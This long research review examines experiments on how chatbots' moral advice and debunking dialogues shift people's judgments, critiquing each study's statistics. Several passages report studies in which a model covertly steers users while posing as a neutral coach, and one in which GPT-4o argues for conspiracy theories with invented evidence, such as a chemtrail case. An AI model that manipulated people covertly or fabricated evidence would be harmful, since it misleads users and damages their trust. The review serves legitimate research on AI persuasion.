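Participants in this experiment didn't have to decide the dilemmas, so it shows which advice they valued but not whether the advice changed their minds. The two can differ. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy, but that language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. In Ikeda's study, the expert and ChatGPT had similar effects on the trolley questions, and Wolff found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisors.

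In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that participants agreed less with verdicts they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. This apparently opposite result may arise because participants were guessing the source, and someone who dislikes a verdict may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. In the hardest dilemmas, including the bridge, participants agreed more with the language models' answers than with the human ones, while tending to assume that the answers they liked came from people.

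Disclosure probably reduces the influence of moral advice only modestly, if at all. The evidence is better for a single piece of advice than for advice from a source people have come to know, which is one reason to look at an experiment with military cadets.

### Advice that reverses itself

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American cadets who spent three months of a strategy course working with an assistant on tasks such as gathering intelligence. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. They first chose without advice. They chose again after reading a written recommendation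 from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and a third time after reading the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 30 cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The groups are too small to exclude a difference of 25 points or so in either direction. Still, many in the robot group changed even though the group's comments included some blunt ones about its authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. (A cadet with a human assistant wrote, "He's an idiot.")

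After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues call this a moral rebound and suggest that the cadets were reasserting their own norms. Some of the written explanations support this interpretation, such as "This was my original answer." However, the cadets moved back only after the same assistant recommended moving in that direction. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less so. Following the latest advice would produce that pattern, but simply returning to their own views would not.

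The rebound therefore does not show that the influence of advice fades by itself. Showing this would require a group that received only the first recommendation and answered again later. The trolley experiments also lasted only one session, whereas Teng and colleagues retested the effects of their chatbot conversations after two weeks.

### Relief, anchoring, deference and argument

In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether advice influences people because they find its arguments convincing. The 1,269 participants read a recommendation either with or without an argument. They followed it just as readily without one, whether it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor.

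That is strong evidence that the written argument didn't cause the shift in judgments in these cases, but it doesn't show that arguments never matter. The main argument for sacrificing one person, that five lives are worth more than one, is so obvious that a bare recommendation may be enough to bring it to mind. The considerations in a dilemma about a dying parent's money are less obvious, so the advice might include one that the reader had missed. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) gave 165 people answers that went against generally accepted norms in moral dilemmas. An AI that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as a human majority did, so explanations may matter more when the advice is hard to accept.

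Another possible explanation is deference, meaning that people follow the advice because they think the advisor knows better. If so, a moral expert should have more influence than a chatbot, and trust in AI should predict who follows a chatbot's advice. But in most of these experiments human and machine advisors differed little or not at all in their influence, and Ikeda found no link with trust in AI. People could defer equally to both, but this is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Landes and colleagues, in which participants had a lower opinion of the machine.

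Anchoring would explain why the advice influenced people regardless of its source or the argument for it. An anchor is a first answer that pulls later answers towards it, even when people have no reason to think it informative. But anchoring should have shifted the judgments of Ikeda's participants in the bridge case too, and the advice shifted them only in the switch case. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had picked the recommendation. If the recommendation still shifted their judgments, the cause could not be deference or a good argument.

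Krügel and colleagues favour the explanation that people follow advice for relief. A dilemma is unpleasant because both options are bad, and any recommendation offers a way out. In the preprint, they argue that people take it and find reasons afterwards. In the published article, they say only that advice "might offer" an easy escape. They also softened the title, from advice that "drives" moral judgments to advice that "can still influence" them.

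Some evidence supports this account. Ikeda found that people who generally struggle to make decisions, and worry afterwards that they chose wrongly, were more likely to change their answer on advice. However, he counted changes by asking people what they would have chosen without advice, and the 2023 experiment had shown how unreliable such answers are. Wolff also concludes that people use advice to save effort. But the largest effect in any of these experiments came from the American bridge case, where most people normally find the choice fairly clear. The cadets also changed their minds after they had already chosen, when they should no longer have felt very torn. Nobody measured relief itself, for example by asking participants how torn they felt before and after the advice.

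Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly, a demand effect that removing the argument or changing the advisor's name does not prevent. Ikeda's bridge result is the best evidence that demand does not fully explain the findings, because those participants could have guessed the purpose just as easily and their answers did not change. Relief seems the most plausible explanation for the switch case, but no single explanation accounts for the bridge case in both countries.

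### How consistent newer models are

Any conclusion about the particular advice ChatGPT gave in December 2022 is now out of date. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put both trolley cases 1,000 times each to two OpenAI models from 2024 and asked for a yes or a no. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. o1-mini, a newer model that spends longer working through a problem before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the person off the bridge, while o1-mini said yes in 40.1% of cases and no in 19.4%, and refused to answer in a third. So a user could get consistent advice from one version and the opposite from the next, without knowing that anything had changed. Pfeffer and colleagues used only one wording for each dilemma, and they note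 that their results are a snapshot.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday conflicts from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Superficial rewording reversed the verdict 7.5% of the time, which is hardly more than noise, since the models gave a different verdict in 4–13% of cases when they received the same text again. But retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases, which are presumably the ones people most want advice about.

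The order of the options can also affect a model's verdict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that some verdicts of the five models it tested depended on which option came first, as human verdicts sometimes do. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases, and further training reduced this to 6.6%. After that training, the model still sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, which matters when users describe their own quarrels.

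Companies have replaced, or will soon replace, the models in these tests, and newer ones may be more consistent. Krügel and colleagues regard consistency as the minimum for a reliable advisor, which seems right for one user with one problem. But consistent advice shifts all users in the same direction instead of different ones. If we take the 2023 bridge figures at face value, a chatbot that recommended pushing the stranger half the time would leave 44% of its readers in favour, compared with 63% for one that always recommended it.

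## Conversations designed to change moral views, with retests two weeks later

In most of the advice experiments, people gave a verdict soon after reading the advice, and the researchers did not ask them again. In two preprints from April 2026, chatbots discussed each case with the participant instead of only recommending an answer, and the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later. Both preprints report that the shift lasted, and both describe it as a change in people's morality or moral values.

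### Two chatbots with opposite ethics

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts break moral rules and are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall.

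In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with it and, after each discussion, judged whether the act was appropriate. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas again without a chatbot. The conversations totaled 6,106 exchanges, or about 49 per person, which is far more exposure than reading one paragraph of advice about a trolley dilemma.

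### Separating concern for rules from concern for outcomes

Counting how many harmful acts a person accepts doesn't show why they accept them. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a well-known dilemma in which townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers and a baby is about to cry and give them away. Someone who approves of smothering the baby may care a great deal about saving the town, or may be less troubled by killing than other people are.

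Process dissociation is a method for telling these apart by presenting the same harm with different stakes. In the second version of the baby dilemma, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so killing the baby no longer prevents a greater harm. Lyu and colleagues used ten dilemmas in which the harm prevents something worse and ten in which it does not.

Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, set out the algebra. The model supposes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, aversion to causing harm leads the person to reject the act with probability D. If neither applies, the person accepts the act. Where the harm does not pay, both inclinations favour rejection, but where it pays, only aversion to harm does:

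P(reject when harm does not pay) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject when harm pays) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = P(reject when harm does not pay) − P(reject when harm pays)

D = P(reject when harm pays) / (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects 80% of harmful actions whose benefits don't outweigh the harm and 50% of those whose benefits do. Her U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her D is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. These percentages are realistic, since participants in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* rejected about 84% and 51%, respectively.

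Now suppose she becomes more tolerant of harm in general, and rejects it in 70% of the dilemmas where it doesn't improve the overall outcome and 40% of those where it does. Her U is still 0.30, but her D falls to 0.57. To raise her U, a chatbot would have to make her more sensitive to whether the harm improves the overall outcome.

The method gives anyone who rejects all 20 harms a D of 1 and a U of 0, however much they care about outcomes. Someone who accepts every harm that leads to a better overall outcome and rejects all the others has a U of 1, but their D is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from the first study and four from the second. Excluding people because of their answers after a conversation can bias a comparison, but here it removed the most utilitarian answers possible, so it probably understated the utilitarian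 chatbot's effect.

It is also unclear what D measures. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects an emotional aversion to harmful acts, and other evidence that it can reflect deliberate thinking about moral rules. They stress that neither score implies a commitment to a moral philosophy, so a higher D need not mean that the deontological chatbot persuaded anyone to adopt deontology.

### How much remained after two weeks

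Researchers often standardise the two scores before comparing groups, as in *Why People with More Emotion Regulation Difficulties Made a More Deontological Judgment*. Lyu and colleagues evidently did too, because some of their average D scores are negative, and the raw scores are probabilities, which can't be negative. In the table, 0 is the average across the whole first study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

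| Score | Chatbot | Before | After the talk | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D (aversion to harm) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| D (aversion to harm) | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups' scores were almost the same before the conversations. Immediately afterward, they differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 on D and 0.98 on U, both in the direction the chatbots had argued for. These are large effects for persuasion research. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U, so 59% of the D difference and 74% of the U difference remained.

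The abstract describes this as "only slight decay", which is generous, since the gap in D shrank by two-fifths in two weeks. The phrase fits better if each group is compared only with its own starting point, as Lyu and colleagues did when they tested for decay. By that measure, the deontological group kept 72% of its rise in D and the utilitarian group kept 81% of its rise in U. But this doesn't account for drift, and the utilitarian group's D rose by 0.15 in those two weeks, when nobody was arguing with them.

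With about 60 people in each group, none of these percentages is precise. The later gap of 0.53 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the shift towards utilitarian judgment is more durable than the shift towards deontological judgment, because only the deontological shift declined by a statistically significant amount. But they did not test whether the two declines, 0.16 and 0.23, differed from each other, and a difference that small would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

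The first study had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot in the second session. The main result, that the two chatbots had different effects, still holds because participants were randomly assigned to them. But the study cannot separate each chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway as people judged the same 20 dilemmas a second and third time.

### From dilemmas to policies

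In the second study, which partly filled this gap, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot, and analysed 274 of them. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, those with the utilitarian chatbot had a higher U (d = 0.67) and about the same D. Those with the deontological chatbot had a higher D (d = 0.77) and a lower U (d = −0.75).

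The researchers aimed for 100 people in each group, and their test statistics imply that 92, 85 and 97 remained after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks. If the groups started out equal, the utilitarian group lost about 15 people and the comparison group about 3. This difference cannot account for the result. Even if those 15 people had the lowest U scores in their group, excluding them would have raised its average by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

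Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the chatbots had discussed. They rated their agreement with each policy and their willingness to vote for it on a 7-point scale. The policies included abortion freedom, legal euthanasia, a ban on most private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists.

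Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot raised people's D, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and less inclined to agree with 10 of them. The estimated reductions range from about 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the largest is for abortion freedom. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

These figures are indirect effects from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. The first is how much the chatbot raised D, and the second is how much lower support for a policy was among people with a higher D. Random assignment supports only the first. Devout people, for example, might have a high D and also oppose abortion for religious reasons. The product would then be negative even if changing someone's D had no effect on their view of abortion. A more direct test is to compare support for the policies between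 people who talked to the deontological chatbot and those who talked to nobody. An indirect effect does not settle how that comparison would turn out, because the chatbot might also have raised support in some other way.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted the pattern. They reason that endorsing a new policy is an act that might break a moral rule, while leaving things as they are feels safer, so people with a stronger aversion to doing harm will tend to reject the policy. This would explain why the same people became less supportive of both euthanasia and the death penalty, which usually appeal to different political camps.

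A less interesting explanation is that people may get into the habit of saying no after a long session with a chatbot that keeps giving reasons against harmful acts. Rejecting nearly everything raises D and lowers U, as happened in the deontological group, and the habit could carry over into the policy questions a few minutes later. The utilitarian chatbot would not create this habit, since it favours some harms and opposes others. Every policy was presented as new, so caution about change and a habit of disagreeing both predict less support. The researchers could have distinguished the two by asking whether to repeal an existing law in some questions and whether to keep it in others.

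### Everyday wrongs

Teng and colleagues used smaller offences, such as a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, or a teammate who passes the ball only to his close friends. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight of these acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot running on ByteDance's language model Doubao. After rating each of the other four, they talked to a second chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants spoke aloud in Chinese and the chatbots replied in text.

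The persuading chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral ethics coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. If the participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot was supposed to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it was supposed to raise more serious concerns, such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random.

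Participants rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rerated all eight about two weeks later. All 47 had been pushed towards leniency on at least one act, and their average rating of those acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had rated a discussed act low enough to be pushed towards strictness, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of undiscussed acts hardly changed, going from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38.

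Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is weak, because someone can realise that a chatbot keeps making excuses for a nepotistic manager and still rate it as pleasant and persuasive. Asking participants what they thought the study was about would have been a better test.

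### A rule that imitates persuasion

This design makes regression to the mean look like persuasion in both directions, because the participant's own first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. A man who usually rates an act 6 might happen to rate it 8 or 4 the first time. Either way, his next rating would on average be 6, and the chatbot would seem to have moved him by 2 points even if he had ignored it.

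Comparison with the undiscussed acts does not remove the problem in the main analysis, because Teng and colleagues averaged the high and low ratings together. High ratings drift down and low ones drift up, so the average stays the same. Their overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. For discussed acts, it counts any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive, so drift from both ends adds up. For undiscussed acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift largely cancels out.

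Regression to the mean made the students in Yu and Chen's test look like conformists, even though they could not see the group ratings. But finding regression to the mean does not rule out influence, as Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) showed in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*. They had 54 students rate the attractiveness of 180 faces twice. Half saw a supposed group rating after each first answer. For the other half, the computer generated a group rating by the same rule but did not display it. Ratings moved towards the group's in both halves, but moved further among the students who had seen it. Both regression and influence were therefore present, and the researchers needed a comparison group subject to the same rule to separate them.

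Teng and colleagues come close to this in their supplement, where they split the undiscussed acts by whether they were first rated above or below 5. In the ratings given straight after the conversation, the discussed acts moved more than the undiscussed ones in both directions, although for leniency the result only just reached significance (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore doesn't seem to explain the immediate shifts by itself. It should also be small over five minutes, since most people can remember the answers they have just given.

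After two weeks, regression to the mean probably has its full effect. Between the second and third ratings, people came to see the undiscussed acts they had rated highly immoral as significantly less immoral, while their ratings of the discussed acts stayed about the same. This seems to show that the chatbot's effect was getting smaller, since the undiscussed acts were catching up with the discussed ones. The difference between the two trends was itself significant (p = 0.033). Teng and colleagues instead read the result as proof that the persuasion lasted independently of regression.

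As an invented example, suppose the high-rated undiscussed acts fell by 0.1 points at first and by 0.6 points in total after two weeks. The discussed acts fell by 0.50 points at first and by 0.67 in total. The effect of the conversation would then be 0.4 points immediately afterwards and less than 0.1 points at the follow-up. Measuring the lasting effect would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in discussed and undiscussed acts that started with equal ratings. The supplement reports tests of each interval separately, but not of the two combined.

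For strictness, the same check involves only about 20 people. Their ratings of the low-rated undiscussed acts also drifted upwards, and the difference in trends was not significant, so the check provides little evidence either way.

A simpler solution would have been to choose the direction of every push at random, as the chatbot did for ratings of 5. Lyu and colleagues assigned participants to chatbots regardless of their earlier answers, so regression to the mean cannot have caused the difference between the groups.

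### Effect sizes that do not fit

Teng and colleagues also claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on a reported rise in Cohen's d from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness and from 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency. But they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

The values of d are almost certainly wrong. When d describes the change within a single group, multiplying it by the square root of the number of people gives the test statistic t. A d of 2.27 with 26 people would mean a t of about 11.6 and a p-value far below one in a million. The preprint reports a p-value of 0.008, which fits a t of about 3.3 and a d of about 0.65.

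The likeliest explanation is that the printed numbers are the standard deviations of the changes, which is the figure one divides by to get d. Carrying out the division produces values that agree with the reported p-values:

| Push and time | Average change in points | d as printed | d after dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter, straight after | 1.25 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.27 | 0.65 |
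| More lenient, straight after | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

On these figures, the effect on strictness shrank relative to the spread of the changes, and the effect on leniency hardly changed. The printed values rose because individual changes became more scattered, as expected after a longer gap. At least one other printed value errs in the opposite direction. The preprint gives a d of 0.181 for the overall persuasion index immediately after the conversation, but the test statistic implies 0.49.

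The preprint suggests that chatbots' influence may last longer than people's, citing earlier work in which conformity to a group faded within about three days. This experiment cannot support the comparison because no human tried to persuade anyone in it. A five-minute discussion also gives people more to remember than a stranger's rating does.

### Changed values or changed answers

Neither preprint shows that anyone's values changed. Lyu and colleagues argue that a shift lasting two weeks must be internalised, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have returned to their old answers. That is a reasonable argument that people weren't just being polite, but the retest used only the 20 dilemmas they had already discussed. People who remember judging that the baby should live may repeat the verdict to be consistent, or may recall the chatbot's point about that particular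 baby.

The policy questions are the best evidence that the effect extends to new cases, but participants answered them in the same session as the conversations and were not retested. The study that did retest participants included no new cases.

In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the effect did not clearly extend even to a second question about the same act, which was how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The overall punishment index moved slightly towards the chatbot's position straight after the conversation (p = 0.026), but the difference had disappeared two weeks later. When the two directions were analysed separately, pushes towards leniency had no significant effect on punishment ratings, and pushes towards strictness raised them only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists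 regard these as different kinds of judgment. Still, someone who had come to think more leniently about nepotism would presumably want the manager punished less. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. The researchers sorted the acts by their immorality ratings, so those ratings would drift back more than the punishment ratings.

A chatbot can also change someone's attitude by appealing to values the person already has. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The model fitted its arguments to each person's answers on a questionnaire about moral values, appealing to values such as fairness or respect for authority. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain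 had disappeared a week later. About 12% of the people assigned to a conversation dropped out during the first session, compared with 1.5% of the others, though the result remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The effect was smaller than those in the two preprints and faded sooner, but it came from a much larger sample and concerned a current political issue on which many people already have a view.

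Lyu and colleagues could design the missing experiment fairly easily by splitting their dilemmas in half, letting the chatbots discuss only one half, and asking about the other half two weeks later. They would also include a third group that had talked about films. If people's judgments shifted as much on the undiscussed dilemmas as on the discussed ones, it would be reasonable to conclude that they had learned to judge differently. Two weeks would still be a short time for testing whether a change in values lasts. Researchers have tracked people for two months after a chatbot talked them out of a conspiracy theory.

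## Dialogues that lower or raise belief in conspiracy theories

The two-month follow-up comes from experiments on beliefs that psychologists had considered unusually hard to change. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. One influential account holds that believers ignore contrary evidence because the theory satisfies a need for control or certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed a simpler explanation in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which is that believers often know a lot about their theory and have their own reasons for holding it, most of which a general rebuttal leaves unanswered. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

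### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The experiments covered 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one sentence. The person rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some people, picked at random, then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and rating and told to talk them out of the belief. The others discussed something harmless with it, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

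In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Belief fell by 21% and 19% of its starting level in the treated groups, compared with 1% and 3% in the comparison groups. The values of Cohen's d, 1.15 and 0.79, are large partly because the researchers excluded anyone who started below 50, which narrowed the spread of the ratings.

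The conversations also lowered belief in theories about current politics, such as fraud in the 2020 US presidential election (by 10.6 points) and the COVID-19 pandemic (by 11.8 points). Belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs. One participant, who had discussed the Illuminati, a supposed secret society, said this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

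Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims the model had made in example conversations on the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 2%, but it shows that the model's claims were mostly true. Roughly 20 participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. The conversations did not significantly reduce their belief, although the estimate is extremely imprecise with so few people.

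### How long the effect lasts and how far it spreads

The researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and the treated group's belief had not moved back. About a third of each group missed the two-month survey. If all of them had returned to their original belief and the effect had held among the rest, about 11 of the 16.8 points would remain.

Following only the treated group can mislead, however, because the researchers had selected people with high first ratings, which may fall through regression to the mean alone. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues give an example in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League. They studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, for example that powerful Jewish families control world events. A conversation with Claude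 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home. The treated group's average fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and was 70.3 about five weeks later, so 80% of the fall remained. But the comparison group's belief had also fallen, and the researchers estimate that only 49% of the effect relative to that group remained.

That estimate is rough because it is based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change, not on a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups. A direct comparison still showed a significant effect on belief at the follow-up. In the 2024 experiment, the groups' belief in theories that participants already believed but had not discussed differed by 6.1 points right after the conversation and 5.3 points two months later. These results suggest that between half and nearly all of the effect remains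 after one or two months, which is still long for a single short conversation.

Average belief in 15 well-known theories, excluding any that a participant had discussed, fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 points in the comparison group. Treated participants might have learned to weigh evidence better, or they might have become more doubtful of everything. To test these explanations, Costello and colleagues also asked about three real conspiracies, including one by the tobacco industry. The treated group became slightly better at distinguishing the real conspiracies from the false ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

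*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports two later experiments that also looked for effects on undiscussed theories, one to two months after the conversations. The results were mixed. The first experiment took place days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Two months later, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who answered a survey about this second incident, those who had discussed the first with the model had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The second experiment followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A month later, the conversations had no detectable effect on theories about a shooting at a church in Michigan. They seemed to lower belief in other popular theories by 3.3 points, but this estimate fell to 2.3 and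 was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

### What the facts do

*Just the Facts* randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation to test which parts matter. The model still reduced belief when people knew it aimed to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when its answers were short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade them. It failed to reduce belief only when it had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

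The dialogues worked when the model presented facts without trying to persuade, but not when it tried to persuade without using facts. This is good evidence that facts matter, and chatbots' political persuasiveness also seems to depend on how much information they supply. The version without facts may also have failed because a model that has to avoid evidence might sound evasive. Participants who said they had been persuaded mostly cited the model's rational, evidence-based approach, but the trolley experiments showed that people can't always tell what has influenced them.

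How people encounter the facts matters. In the Trump experiment, 789 people took part, and the analysis covered the 472 who held a conspiratorial view of the shooting, such as that it was staged. The conversation lowered their belief by 7.0 points more than a chat about pets did, and by 5.6 points more than reading a list of 15 checked facts with references, so the list had very little effect. Unlike the model, the list could not respond to what a particular person had said, and people may have given it less attention.

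Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives at that point, so the model had little evidence to use. It relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging patience, recommending reliable sources and asking what evidence would change the person's mind. More was known about Kirk's killer, and there the model argued much as it did about older theories, but the effect was hardly larger (7.5 points). If only the supply of facts mattered, we would expect a bigger difference, although the two experiments also used different versions of Google's Gemini. Both effects were smaller than those in the 2024 experiments. The analysis included 34 conversations in which the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, but removing them made no real difference to the immediate effects.

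### Who seems to be talking

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept corrections more readily when they think they come from a machine, which might seem neutral or make admitting a mistake less embarrassing. They told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The label made no detectable difference. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in words that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

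Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their team, based in the Netherlands and Germany, is independent of the group that ran the other debunking experiments. They studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who had a negative view of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Relative to a comparison group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to Claude Sonnet 4, and by 13.8 points among people who thought the same model was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

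Much of this difference may come from excluding participants. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human, leaving 182 in that group. People who resist the arguments may also be more likely to notice the deception. If the 87 had not changed their belief at all, including them would cut the human label's advantage from about 6 points to under 2. The advantage would disappear if they had become about 5 points more convinced of their theory.

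Neither study supports the idea that the dialogues work because people trust machines more than humans, but distrust can still weaken a model's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive when researchers had portrayed it as politically biased, and were less willing to let AI challenge their views again. A similar warning did not reduce the influence of a slanted writing assistant on its users. People can more easily discount an opponent's words in a debate than an assistant's words that have become part of their own essay.

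### Arguing for the theory

In all these experiments, the model argued against the conspiracy theory and the facts mostly supported its case, so the results cannot show whether it would have been less convincing if it had been wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, they also allowed the model to invent evidence.

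In one conversation, a participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated this idea 49 out of 100. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence. The participant first remarked tentatively that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, but soon wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power", and their rating rose to 99. Afterwards, the researchers told the participant that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o rebutted its earlier false claims in a second conversation. It explained, for example, that the trails are contrails, which form when water vapour condenses behind an aircraft. The participant's final rating was 10.

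Most people moved much less. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The corresponding changes were a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size in either experiment.

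Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversations must have caused the difference of about 25 points between the two groups. It is less certain that the arguments for and against contributed equally, since nobody had a neutral conversation. If describing a theory in detail makes people slightly more inclined to believe it, the arguments for it would seem more persuasive than they were, and the arguments against it less so. Costello and colleagues left out a neutral group because belief had barely changed in earlier neutral groups, but those consisted of believers, not people who were unsure.

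Very large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of these participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds drastically. But average belief started at 55, so there was more room to fall than to rise, and someone who started at 65 could move 40 points only by falling. Comparing only people who started close to 50 would be a fairer test.

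People liked the misleading model at least as much as the truthful one. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments stronger, its information newer and its manner more collaborative, and they did not find it more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale after talking to the misleading model and by 0.37 points after talking to the truthful one. In one analysis that pools all four experiments, the truthful model got better ratings, but this is hard to reconcile with the separate results and may be an error. People probably find it more pleasant to talk to a model that supports an idea they already find half plausible than to one that attacks it.

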